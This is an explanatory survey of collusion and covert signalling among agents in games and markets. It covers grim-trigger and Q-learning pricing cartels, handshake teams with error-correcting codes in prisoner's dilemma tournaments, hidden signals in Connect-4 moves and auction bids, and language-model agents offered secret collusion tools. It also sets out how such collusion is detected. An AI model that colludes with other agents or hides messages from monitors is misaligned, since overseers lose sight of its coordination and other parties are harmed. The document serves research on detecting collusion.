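# Collusion and covert signalling among AI agents in games, and how to detect them

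## What counts as collusion in a game

Collusion is play in which two or more participants help each other at the expense of others. Card players do it by raising for each other, bidders by letting each other win, and firms by keeping their prices high together. AI agents (programs or models that choose their own moves) now take part in such games and markets, and some come to collude without being instructed to. Collusion is hard to detect because each move may be legal on its own, and an outsider usually has little more than a record of each participant's moves.

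A record of agents' moves may not show whether they colluded. If two agents both choose the move labelled "cooperate" in every round of a thousand-round game, they may have settled into an arrangement that each would punish the other for breaking. But two programs that can only cooperate would produce the same record, as would two learners that have never discovered that another move scores higher. The record also doesn't show whether anyone outside the pair is worse off.

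### Seats, policies and equilibrium

A seat is a position in a game, such as first bidder or dealer's left, and an agent is whatever occupies it. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013), a study of poker, distinguishes between the two because the same agent may occupy any seat, just as a chess program must be able to play White or Black. The paper uses "position" for seat. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its moves in every situation that could come up, including those that never do, so a policy can contain a threat that never appears in a record of play.

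A policy is a best response if it earns its player the most, given the other players' policies. When every player uses a best response, the policies form a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. Many game-playing programs learn their policies through self-play, which means training against copies of themselves. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the self-play method that Mazrooei and colleagues used converges to a Nash equilibrium. It is not guaranteed to do so with three players, which is also the smallest number at which two players in a zero-sum game can work together against the third.

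### The prisoner's dilemma and the threat behind cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each earns R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns T = 5 and leaves the cooperator with S = 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would earn more if both cooperated.

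Repetition changes this, provided that the players care enough about later rounds. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of a payoff one round from now relative to the same payoff today. Suppose both players use permanent retaliation, which economists call a grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating collects

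R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects collects T once. After that the other player defects in every round, the best reply is to defect as well, and the total comes to

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and comparing them shows that cooperation pays at least as well when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, loyalty is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.4, loyalty is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so the threat no longer deters defection. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), grim-trigger policies can hold prices at the monopoly level from a δ of about 0.40. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither can do better by stopping alone.

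Two unconditional cooperators would produce an identical record, but either player could switch to defecting and collect 5 every round, for a discounted total of 50 at δ = 0.9 instead of 30. Their cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, and it lasts only because neither policy ever defects.

### How a program learns such a policy

Nobody has to write the threat into the program. A Q-learner, the kind of agent in much of the research on pricing, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and move a. The entry is an estimate of the present and discounted future payoff from making that move there. After playing a in s, receiving payoff π and landing in situation s′, the learner updates that one entry:

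Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the moves a′ available next and the learning rate α sets how far new experience overrides old. Usually the agent plays the move with the highest entry, and now and then it tries one at random. In the baseline of Calvano and colleagues the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices that makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries, enough room for a table to hold a low price in reply to a rival's cut and a high price otherwise. A bandit learner has no situations and no future in its rule, which shrinks to Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + απ. It tracks how well each move has paid lately. The rival's behaviour does reach it through those payoffs, but it cannot hold a policy of the form "if you cut, I cut", and so it cannot threaten.

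Q-learning finds the optimal policy in a stable environment if it explores enough. This is no longer guaranteed when two Q-learners play each other, because each keeps changing the environment in which the other learns. Researchers therefore have to check afterwards whether the learners' final strategies are best responses to each other.

### Joint benefit at someone else's cost

Mazrooei and colleagues define collusion as two or more parties deliberately cooperating to the detriment of the others, and they distinguish it from cheating. Cheaters use actions or information that the rules do not allow, as when two poker players tell each other their cards, while colluders make only legal moves. Their example of collusion is a player who raises whenever a partner has raised, regardless of his own cards, so that the double raise drives the other players out of the hand.

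The distinction is useful, although a real case can fall on both sides of it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had four language models play Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which players lay cards face down and the next player may challenge the claim. The researchers offered pairs of players two secret aids. One was a private channel through which partners could reveal their hands, which is cheating in the poker sense. The other was a hint to leave a partner's bluffs unchallenged and target everyone else, which a player can do without making an illegal move.

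It is hard to establish that a program did something "deliberately". In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) therefore defined collusion by payoffs alone. They left out intention and secrecy, arguing that the harm is the same without them. Their definition compares two sets of policies, a baseline and an alternative, for a group of at least two colluders and a separate group of at least one victim. The alternative is weakly collusive relative to the baseline if every colluder has a higher expected payoff under it and every victim has a lower one. It is strongly collusive if both sets of policies are also Nash equilibria.

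In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim clause can determine whether mutual cooperation counts as collusion. If the players are two neighbours deciding whether to help clear a shared path, mutual cooperation raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3 and harms nobody, so it is not collusion under either version of the definition. In a second case, the players are sellers, "cooperate" means charging a high price, "defect" means undercutting, and there is also a customer whose benefit falls from, say, 6 to 1 when both prices stay high. The sellers have the same payoffs, policies and record of moves as the neighbours, but their cooperation is collusion because it harms the customer. The collusion is strong if the sellers rely on permanent retaliation and δ is at least 0.5, since mutual undercutting and mutual high prices are both equilibria (the customer can do no better than buy). It is only weak if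 the sellers cooperate unconditionally.

The forum essay *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* draws the sceptical conclusion in its title from cases like these. For the firms involved, a price cartel is a solved coordination problem. If a monitoring program and a human auditor together shut down an agent that was trying to hack a data centre, the agent could complain that it was the victim of a coalition, and under the payoff definition it would be right. Somebody must decide whose losses count, because analysing the moves cannot settle that.

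The weak version also wrongly counts two poker players as colluding if they separately take lessons and then win more from a third. The strong version excludes most such cases because it requires equilibria, and the players' strategies before the lessons were not best responses. But the strong version is hard to apply to language models. Zeng and Rudzicz test only for weak collusion, since their agents need not play equilibria and they do not do the analysis needed to check whether they do. Their baseline is play without the secret aids, which at least keeps general differences in skill out of the comparison.

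Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, reject definitions of collusion based on payoffs because, they argue, it is unclear whether a language model has a consistent utility to raise or lower. Instead, they let the platform's operator label certain actions harmful, and they count a group as colluding when its members communicate and then take those actions. Communication includes observing what another agent did earlier, so two grim-trigger sellers would qualify without exchanging messages. Ideally, they would also require that the harmful action would not have happened without the communication, but they drop this condition in practice because testing it takes counterfactual runs, which an observer often cannot make.

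Collusion can also harm a task that all the agents share. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing agents that are supposed to serve one joint objective, measures collusion by how far a coalition lowers the result below the cooperative optimum.

Secrecy is better treated as a property of some signals than as part of the definition of collusion, although some definitions require it. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) counts coordination as collusion only if it is secret and against the designer's rules, and one commenter on the forum essay defines collusion as a secret agreement. A reply there cites the OpenAI agents that coordinated over an unsanctioned message board in 2026. People called this collusion even though investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to be hiding from humans. Price-setting is an even clearer counterexample, because sellers can sustain a cartel with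 prices that everybody can read.

### Why economists ask for enforcement

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, starts from a different worry, that high prices can have innocent causes. If firms persuade a government to impose a price floor, prices rise and customers pay more, but no firm is holding any other to an arrangement. For Harrington, collusion means that firms use strategies which reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for leaving. The punishment has to be severe enough to outweigh the gain from undercutting, and carrying it out has to be in the punishers' own interest. (American courts look for something else again, an agreement, and in practice nearly always for evidence that the firms communicated.)

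Calvano and colleagues adopt the economists' usage because high prices that are best responses to each other may last, whereas an owner will probably replace an algorithm that sets high prices because it has failed to learn. They cite a 2008 experiment in which Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted output, which keeps prices up, and restricted it even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such learners cannot sustain a punishment scheme, so the threat of retaliation cannot explain the low output.

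Whether a pricing game involves collusion can depend on the definition. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) discusses a seller that draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts, and a rival that learns the best response. Prices settle above the competitive level, both sellers profit, and their policies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This is strong collusion under the payoff definition if customers count as victims. It is not collusion under Harrington's definition, because there is no punishment. Hartline also concludes that it is not collusion, because collusion takes at least two complicit parties and the second seller is only doing what any good pricing algorithm does.

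However, a definition that requires enforcement is too narrow. Mazrooei and colleagues built colluding poker agents that value a partner's winnings almost as highly as their own, as partners who split the money afterwards would. These agents keep cooperating without any threat of punishment. So it seems best to define collusion as joint benefit at others' expense, and to treat enforcement as a separate question about how agents sustain it in a particular case. Collusion is tacit when agents sustain it purely by reacting to one another's moves, with no messages or agreement.

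### What an observer can look for

Gains and losses are the easiest to measure, given a baseline. In markets the usual baseline is the equilibrium of a single round, and Calvano and colleagues place a result between that and monopoly with an outcome index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Δ is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the fully collusive outcome. For the two sellers above, the competitive profit is 1 and the joint maximum is 3, so an average of 2.5 gives Δ = 0.75. They reach that average if both hold the high price in three rounds out of four and both undercut in the fourth, or if they take turns undercutting each other. Both patterns get the same score because the index measures only how much the sellers gain. Small values also need careful interpretation, because the simulated sellers choose from a grid of prices, and settling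 on the grid point just above the competitive price would already put Δ near 0.12. For card games, which have no monopoly profit to compare with, Mazrooei and colleagues tabulate how much each agent's moves help or hurt every other agent.

An unbroken run of cooperation gives no evidence about whether the agents' moves depend on each other, because the moves never vary. An agent playing grim trigger, for example, would respond to a defection by defecting permanently, but that response never appears in the data if no one defects. Even when moves do vary together, the cause may not be strategic. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes work in which learners keep prices high only because their estimation errors are correlated.

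Having one seat deviate distinguishes unconditional cooperators from grim triggers, since a defector at δ = 0.9 ends up with 50 against the former and 14 against the latter. Learned policies are seldom so clear-cut. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained pairs of pricing algorithms that can reach collusive prices and found that punishment made a one-period deviation unprofitable in 36% of simulations. Where punishment did not support the high prices, deviating was typically profitable, but only by hundredths of a percent. An algorithm could easily miss a gain that small, so high prices might persist for a long time with almost no enforcement.

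## Teams in prisoner's dilemma tournaments: recognition and sacrifice

In some tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, programs have cooperated without the threat of punishment because one person wrote several entries that could recognise each other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made such tournaments famous with his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Each researcher entered one program, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both of his tournaments. For the twentieth anniversary, Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao repeated the experiment, in July 2004 and April 2005 according to the organisers' book, *The Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*. It was still a round robin, in which every program plays every other and the highest total wins, but some leagues added noise, which flips a move at random. Researchers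 could also enter more than one program, and several entered teams.

### How a team works

The group that won in 2004 came from the University of Southampton. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe how its programs behaved. One program is the leader and the others are helpers (many papers say master and slaves). A game of 200 rounds goes as follows:

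1. Each team program opens with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever the opponent does. The leader has one sequence and the helpers share another. This is the handshake.
2. Each program compares the opponent's opening with the two sequences it knows.
3. Two helpers that recognise each other cooperate for the rest of the game.
4. A helper that recognises the leader also cooperates, while the leader defects in every round. The leader earns 5 a round and the helper nothing.
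5. Against a stranger, a helper defects for the rest of the game. The leader cooperates twice and then plays tit-for-tat.

A helper gives the leader nearly 1,000 points over a whole game. A rival that plays the same helper soon falls into mutual defection and earns about 200, so each helper puts the leader about 800 points ahead of every rival.

No threat enforces the helper's sacrifice. A helper could earn 1 point a round instead of 0 by defecting against its leader, so its policy is not a best response. The arrangement also doesn't fit the payoff definition of collusion that Foxabbott and colleagues proposed, which requires every colluder to gain, unless payoff means the author's prize rather than the helper's score.

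A program from outside the team might play the leader's opening and be treated as the leader, so Southampton gave the leader its own sequence. Because programs met only once, a rival had little chance to learn it.

A team from Graz in Austria repeated its handshake throughout the game. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this team CosaNostra, its leader the Godfather and its helpers Hitmen. In the first round the Godfather cooperates and the Hitman defects. The Godfather's next two moves signal the length of the interval to the next handshake: two defections mean 26 rounds, two cooperations mean 8, and the mixed pairs mean 15 or 19. The Godfather then defects and the Hitman cooperates until the next handshake is due. If a supposed Godfather cooperates at the wrong moment, the Hitman defects for the rest of the game. If a supposed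 Hitman defects at the wrong moment, the Godfather switches to OmegaTitForTat, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that Slany and Kienreich also entered on its own.

The Godfather loses between 5 and 9 points in each handshake. It earns 0 instead of 5 in the round where it cooperates and the Hitman defects, and 2 points less than usual for each cooperation among the two message moves. But the Godfather also needs good scores against strangers, and opening with a cooperation helps because some of them, such as grim trigger, never cooperate again after a defection.

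### The tournaments of 2004 and 2005

The standard league of 2004, which had no noise, had 223 entries, 112 of them from Southampton. Slany and Kienreich, who call this group STAR, noticed that 112 is the smallest possible majority of 223, but came to think this was a coincidence. Rogers and colleagues explain that they reached 112 by entering four teams of 28, with two policies for the leaders and two for the helpers.

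STAR programs took the first three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. The best individual strategies were grim trigger, with 100,611, and OmegaTitForTat, with 100,604, so the winner finished 16% ahead of them. The CosaNostra leader came sixth with 96,291. The STAR team also affected how its victims ranked against each other. About half the programs in the field defected against strangers, which suited grim trigger because it stops cooperating after a single defection. OmegaTitForTat lost points trying to restore cooperation with opponents that would never cooperate.

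CosaNostra had fewer than ten members that year. Its creators had also submitted an "Emperor" with 11,110 numbered clones, of which the organisers admitted one. Slany and Kienreich estimated that each additional helper would have added 1,000 points to their leader's score and 200 to everyone else's. The leader finished 20,766 points behind the winner, so 26 more helpers would have closed the gap, or a few more to make up for the points lost in handshakes.

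The teams broke no rule, since the call for entries allowed cooperating strategies. *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), the university's announcement, describes agents that "collude". But Slany and Kienreich hid one team by inventing a Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu, and submitting further colluding programs under his name. They used a free email account and included a few deliberate spelling mistakes. As far as they could tell, the organisers never noticed.

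For 2005 the organisers capped each entry at 20 programs. The Godfather won the standard league of 192 programs with the help of 20 Hitmen, and Ionescu's leader came fifth. The noisy league had 165 programs. *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) reports average points per game of 433.8 for BWIN, the Southampton leader, 414.1 for IMM01, the leader of another team, and 408.0 for DBSz, Au's own best individual program. The Godfather didn't reach the top 25 in the noisy league.

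Au then recalculated the scores without the games against some of the helpers. With three helpers removed from each of three teams, DBSz overtook IMM01, and with nine removed it overtook BWIN. The teams ranked where they did more because of their size than because of how well their leaders played. Au and Nau (2006) conclude in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* that DBSz would have won if the organisers had capped teams at ten programs.

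### Repairing a handshake that noise has damaged

In the noisy leagues each move had a chance γ of coming out as its opposite, with γ = 0.1 in 2005. A handshake of L moves succeeds only if both players' moves all come out as intended, so the probability of mutual recognition is

P(recognise) = (1 − γ)^(2L).

A longer handshake fails more often, but a shorter one lets in more strangers. There are 2^L possible openings and the team uses two of them, so, averaged over all choices of sequence,

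P(tell a stranger apart) = 1 − 2/2^L.

Rogers and colleagues found that handshakes of about seven moves worked best without noise. At a noise level of γ = 0.1, a seven-move handshake would still expose 98% of strangers, but two teammates would recognise each other only 23% of the time. The best length fell to three moves. At that length, teammates recognise each other about half the time, and a quarter of strangers pass as members.

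Rogers and colleagues protected their programs' recognition signals from noise with error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send data over unreliable lines. Such a code uses only a few of the possible sequences, chosen to be very different from each other. In 2004, Southampton used a Hamming code with 16 valid sequences of seven moves, any two of which differ in at least three places. If noise flips one move, the result is still closer to the intended sequence than to any other valid one, so the receiving program reads it correctly. In 2005, Southampton used a Bose-Chaudhuri-Hocquenghem (BCH) code, which has 32 valid sequences of 15 moves and can correct up to three flipped moves.

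| Handshake at γ = 0.1 | Moves | Tells a stranger apart | Teammates recognise each other | Leader's score relative to tit-for-tat, team of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 | 1.141 |
| Hamming code | 7 | 0.875 | 0.723 | 1.184 |
| BCH code | 15 | 0.937 | 0.892 | 1.221 |

The last column comes from simulated tournaments against 18 standard strategies. The BCH handshake is five times as long as the uncorrected one, but it is reliable enough to be worth the extra moves. In *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006) chose handshakes unlike the openings they expected from rivals, because noise can easily turn a similar opening into the handshake.

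In these simulations, noise helped the smaller teams. A team of two never won without noise, but won 48% of tournaments at γ = 0.1. A team of five's win rate rose from 90% to 96%. Noise hurts players that rely on retaliation, because one accidental defection can make two tit-for-tat players punish each other for many rounds, whereas teammates that have recognised each other keep cooperating.

This also defeats some changes to the tournament format. Other researchers had proposed repeated tournaments that drop the lowest scorer each time, expecting sacrificed helpers to go first. This format worked moderately well without noise. But in the noisy simulations, the four helpers in a team of five each scored about 2.29 a round, more than the best outsider's 2.22, so they stayed in. The team of five won every time when the format dropped the player with the lowest score over all tournaments so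 far. It won 55% of the time when only the latest tournament counted, because chance then had more effect on who was dropped. The abstract of *Engineering design of strategies* likewise reports that groups have an advantage in evolutionary competitions.

### When sacrifice pays

Two programs score 2R = 6 points a round between them when they cooperate, but T + S = 5 when one exploits the other. Sacrifice lowers the team's total by one point a round, so it can be worthwhile only if the leader's points count for more than the helper's.

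In an example with six programs, three form a team, and the three outsiders cooperate with programs that cooperate and defect against those that defect. Each program plays the other five. The scores below are points per round summed over those five games, ignoring points lost during handshakes.

| How the team plays | Best member | Each of the other two | Each outsider | Team sum | Team mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
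| Cooperates with everybody | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Helpers let the leader exploit them, cooperate with outsiders | 19 | 12 | 15 | 43 | 14.3 |
| Helpers let the leader exploit them, defect against outsiders | 19 | 6 | 11 | 31 | 10.3 |
| No leader; cooperates inside, defects against outsiders | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 9 |

If the best member's score decides the winner, as it did in 2004 and 2005, sacrifice wins. The leader finishes 4 points ahead of the outsiders when the helpers cooperate with them and 8 points ahead when the helpers defect, because defecting lowers the outsiders' scores without raising the leader's.

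Scoring by sum reverses this when teams are the same size. If the three outsiders also count as a team, their sums in the four rows are 45, 45, 33 and 27, so the colluders tie if they cooperate with everybody and lose by 2 points in both rows with a sacrifice. But summing gives an advantage to whoever enters more programs. Even the colluders' 31 points in the third row beat the 11 points of an outsider who entered alone.

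Scoring a team by its members' mean score removes the reward for entering more players and for sacrificing some to help another, but the team can still gain by defecting against outsiders. For example, if four team members cooperate with each other and defect against two outsiders, the members average 11 points and the outsiders 7. Slany and Kienreich derive that, in general, a leaderless group of this kind beats peaceful players only when it makes up more than half the field.

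The tournament results only partly fit this. Au and Nau averaged each leader's score with those of its helpers and found that DBSz did much better than the teams. In the noisy simulations of Rogers and colleagues, however, a team of five averaged 2.35 a round against 2.22 for the best outsider, so it would have won on the mean as well. The results probably differ because the teams faced different opponents. DBSz treats an unexpected defection as deliberate only if it is repeated, so it keeps cooperation going under noise almost as well as a team does, which few of the 18 standard strategies can do. In both cases the handshake raises the team's average, while the sacrifice lowers it.

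Slany and Kienreich also worked out how many helpers can make up for a leader that plays badly. Let the field have n programs, m of them helpers that defect against outsiders. Suppose the leader averages B a round against the others, while the best individual strategy averages a higher A. The leader's total is B(n − m) + Tm and the individual's is A(n − m) + Pm, so the leader wins when

m/n > (A − B)/(A − B + T − P).

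With A = 3 and B = 2.5, the threshold is 0.5/4.5, or one ninth of the field. A leader that gives up half a point per round against ordinary opponents still wins if slightly more than 11% of the entrants are its helpers.

A prize can strengthen the incentive to collude. In *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018), the tournament winner received the accumulated payoffs of all the agents, a rule intended to tempt learning agents into collusion.

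### Is collusion undecidable?

Slany and Kienreich argue that no general method can recognise colluding strategies, even from their source code. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable: no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

They first define a simplified collusion problem: given two programs and two numbers i and j, decide whether, after the first i moves, the next j moves are all defections by one program and all cooperations by the other. The first i moves leave room for a handshake, and the next j are the exploitation. Any program M can be used to build two players. Player 1 runs M and, if M ever stops, outputs i cooperations and then j defections. Player 2 outputs i + j cooperations. The pair shows the collusive pattern if and only if M stops. A program that solved the collusion problem for every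 pair would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but it has little to do with hidden signals, because the two players never look at each other's moves. The only difficulty is determining whether Player 1 ever finishes its computation, and an organiser can remove it by disqualifying any program that takes more than a second over a move. Playing the 200 rounds then shows whether the pattern occurs between two given entrants. If the programs randomise, the organiser can run the match many times.

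It is harder to find out whether a program would serve some partner that is not in the tournament. For a deterministic program, this can be settled in principle by testing every history of moves its opponent could have produced, since there are finitely many. But there are 2^199 of them before the last move alone, about 8 × 10^59, which is far too many to test. Reading the source code may be quicker (the Hitman's fits on a page), although an author who wants to hide a trigger can make that much slower.

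The definition is also too broad. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge that an unconditional defector and an unconditional cooperator together satisfy it, whether or not anyone planned this. They add that formal methods alone cannot determine what is really collusion.

Crude teams are nevertheless easy to find in a finished tournament. Au identified three from the results of the 2005 noisy league. DBSz averaged about 260 points a game against these teams' helpers, close to what mutual defection yields under noise, and about 530 against most other programs. BWIN and IMM01 scored over 600 against some of their own helpers, more than mutual cooperation can yield in 200 rounds. Au had entered 20 programs, so he checked those too. When he left most of them out, the scores of most other programs fell, which means that his entries had been raising outsiders' scores, whereas a team's helpers lower them.

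### The innocent suspects of 2005

One league in 2005 admitted only one program from each team, to keep groups out. A program named APavlov won it, 1.2% ahead of OmegaTitForTat. Slany and Kienreich's explanation was that some of the lowest-scoring entries may have been planted to help APavlov. Three entries scored less than a program that moves at random and less than one that always plays the opposite of its opponent's last move, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The explanation is plausible because APavlov's author, Jia-wei Li, had also entered the team behind IMM01 in the noisy league.

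The move records seemed to confirm it. These are the first 13 rounds between APavlov and one of the three, TCO3 (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| Program | Moves |
|---|---|
| TCO3 | C D D C C D D C C C C C C |
| APavlov | C C D D C C D D D D D D D |

After a few varied moves, TCO3 cooperated on every move while APavlov defected on every move, the same pattern as between a Hitman and its Godfather. A second low scorer, ALT, played the same moves as TCO3 against APavlov. Neither TCO3 nor ALT did this against plain tit-for-tat.

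But the two losers also began to give way to OmegaTitForTat, and Slany and Kienreich knew they had made no arrangement with anybody. They concluded that their suspicion of APavlov was most likely mistaken too. APavlov and OmegaTitForTat both try to correct for an opponent's occasional mistakes, and their attempts happened to trigger exploitable behaviour in the two losers, which then played the role of CosaNostra's Hitman without belonging to a team.

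A reconstruction of APavlov in Axelrod, a public software library of strategies for the game, supports them. The program plays tit-for-tat for six moves and then sorts its opponent into one of five classes. TCO3's first six moves fit none of the specific patterns, so APavlov classes it as "Random" and starts defecting. These rules reproduce APavlov's row in the table exactly, without any provision for a partner. The program re-sorts its opponent every six moves, so if TCO3 had kept cooperating, APavlov would have reclassified it as "Cooperative" after round 18 and begun to cooperate in return, whereas a Godfather would have kept defecting.

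Slany and Kienreich concluded from the episode that collusion is essentially undetectable when such simple triggers are present. That is true of the record of a single pairing, which looked the same as a planned sacrifice. They changed their minds after seeing the same two programs play a third opponent, whose code they had written themselves.

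## How signals are hidden in moves, bids and talk

The handshakes in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments could lose their teams points, because a program with only two moves can hardly signal without affecting the score. In other games, a player often has several moves that are about equally good and can signal to a partner by choosing among them, with little or no effect on the score. Computer scientists call this a covert channel, a way of communicating through something not meant for communication, such as the choice of move or the timing of a program's replies.

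### What a move can carry

The sender needs at least two moves of nearly equal value, the partner has to see which one the sender picks, and both must read it the same way. Murdoch and Zieliński (2004), in *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games*, describe a simple rule for board games. The partners number the n equivalent moves in some obvious order, such as left to right, and the sender plays the rth move to send the number r. The most that one turn can carry is then

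C = log₂ n bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a player has 4, 2 and 8 equivalent moves on three successive turns, there are 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 possible sequences, which is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 bits. A card player may get less out of the same number of moves, because a partner who can't see the hand may not know which cards were interchangeable. Ritchey and Rego (2012), in *Covert Channels in Combinatorial Games*, present a general framework for building such channels.

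Partners can send more information if they also use slightly worse moves, but they lose points by doing so. Suppose two moves are worth 10 points each and a third is worth 9.4. Choosing between the two good moves sends 1 bit without losing any points. Choosing among all three equally often sends log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and loses an average of 0.2 points a turn. The partners do better if they reserve the poor move for a rare message. Playing it one time in five still sends about 1.52 bits a turn and loses only 0.12 points. The signal is worth sending if the partner can use the information to gain more points than are lost.

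A signal that doesn't weaken a player's game can still be noticeable. If nearly everyone plays the leftmost of several equivalent moves, a player who keeps varying the choice will stand out to anyone who counts how often each move is played, even though no single move looks like a mistake.

### Foxes and Chickens at Connect-4

Murdoch and Zieliński used a channel of this kind to win a programming contest at the University of Cambridge. The programs played a variant of Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping tokens into a seven-column grid, or passing, and the first to line up four wins. The contest began with a league, and the top five programs went on to a knockout. The organisers did not permit open communication, but their rules did not explicitly prohibit collusion. Each program received only its opponent's move, sent as a number.

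Three people from the research group entered ten programs each. All the programs followed a strategy that guaranteed at least a draw and usually left several moves open. They chose among these moves with a pseudo-random number generator that started from a shared secret number, so each could compute the move a partner would make. If an opponent made every expected move up to the tenth, the programs treated it as a partner. By then between 960 and 5,760 sequences were possible, or roughly 10 to 12.5 bits, so a stranger choosing at random among the same moves would pass at most about once in 960 games. The programs used all of this capacity only to decide whether the opponent was a partner, because a false match would have made them deliberately lose a game to a rival.

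When two colluding programs recognised each other, the lower-ranked one passed on every turn until it lost. The two top-ranked programs, called Foxes, therefore beat all the other colluders, and the four Roosters beat the 24 Chickens. The Foxes finished the league with 142 points each, and Roosters took the other three places in the knockout. The lowest-scoring of these Roosters had 129 points, while the best program outside the group had 99.

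The strong outsiders, like APavlov in the 2005 tournament, had accidental helpers. Six weak entries, which seemed to play roughly at random, lost to good programs but mostly drew with the colluders, whose strategy was too cautious to beat them. Each weak entry therefore helped the strong outsiders much as a Chicken helped a Fox. The team needed its Chickens and Roosters to outnumber the six weak entries, and it had 28 of them.

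Only the losing programs, the Chickens, contained code to recognise their partners, so an inspector who read only the Foxes' code would have found no evidence of collusion. Murdoch and Zieliński suggest looking for players who are exceptionally unlucky, or whose skill seems to change suddenly during a game. They also rescored the league by repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring programs, along with the points that others had won against them. This eliminated all the Chickens but left the Foxes tied with the strong outsiders, because these programs all drew with each other.

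### Market numbers in the last digits of bids

Human bidders found a similar channel in an American auction of radio licences. Between August 1996 and January 1997 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 numbered markets. Bidding ran in rounds and stayed open on every licence until a round passed without a new bid. After each round the FCC published all the bids and the bidders' names.

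Bids were in whole dollars and often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions. The last three digits hardly affected the price, but their 1,000 possible values were enough to identify any of the 493 markets. The bidders didn't need to agree on a code beforehand, because the markets already had numbers.

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) reconstructs a case of signalling through the last digits of bids. USWest and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59 USWest also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid since round 24. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than its earlier bid to get Waterloo back. It then bid for Rochester once more, and USWest outbid it in another Iowa town, again with a bid ending in 378. McLeod made no further bid for Rochester. The last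 digits would have cost USWest at most $378, but USWest also risked winning licences it had not been seeking.

Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for other apparent punishments, in which a bidder entered a market it had shown no interest in for ten rounds and displaced a rival that had just outbid it elsewhere. They checked the results by hand and confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation. In 23 of these, the bidder put market numbers in the digits of its bids, and in 12 it won the licence it wanted. In the other 14, the digits contained no code, and the bidder succeeded in seven. The success rates are almost the same, so the digits may have added little to a threat that was already clear from the timing. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers discarded uncoded bids whose purpose was ambiguous.

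Digits can also form a pattern without carrying a message. One bidder, NorthCoast, ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature. Another 1,551 bids ended in 1, most likely to beat a rival's round number by a dollar.

The signals' effect on prices is harder to determine. Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. On the two blocks open to bidders of every size, they paid $2.50 per inhabitant, while everyone else paid $4.34. This gap remained after Cramton and Schwartz controlled for market characteristics, although it could still reflect other differences between the six and their rivals. But licences won after a successful signal were not noticeably cheaper than comparable ones. Cramton and Schwartz think this comparison understates the effect, because bidders signalled where competition was fiercest and because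 the threat of retaliation could lower prices even where nobody carried it out. They add that the apparent signalling may be coincidental, and they make no claim about the bidders' intentions.

The Department of Justice (1998) alleged that Omnipoint had used three-digit codes to agree with a rival not to bid against each other, and that this cost the Treasury revenue. It also sued two other firms, and all three settled without admitting or denying guilt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases* (1998). In a later auction, the FCC made bidders choose from nine fixed increments, which cut the information a bid could carry from about 10 bits to 3.2. This makes it harder to write a market number into a bid, but a bidder can still retaliate.

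### Instructed, offered and unprompted collusion

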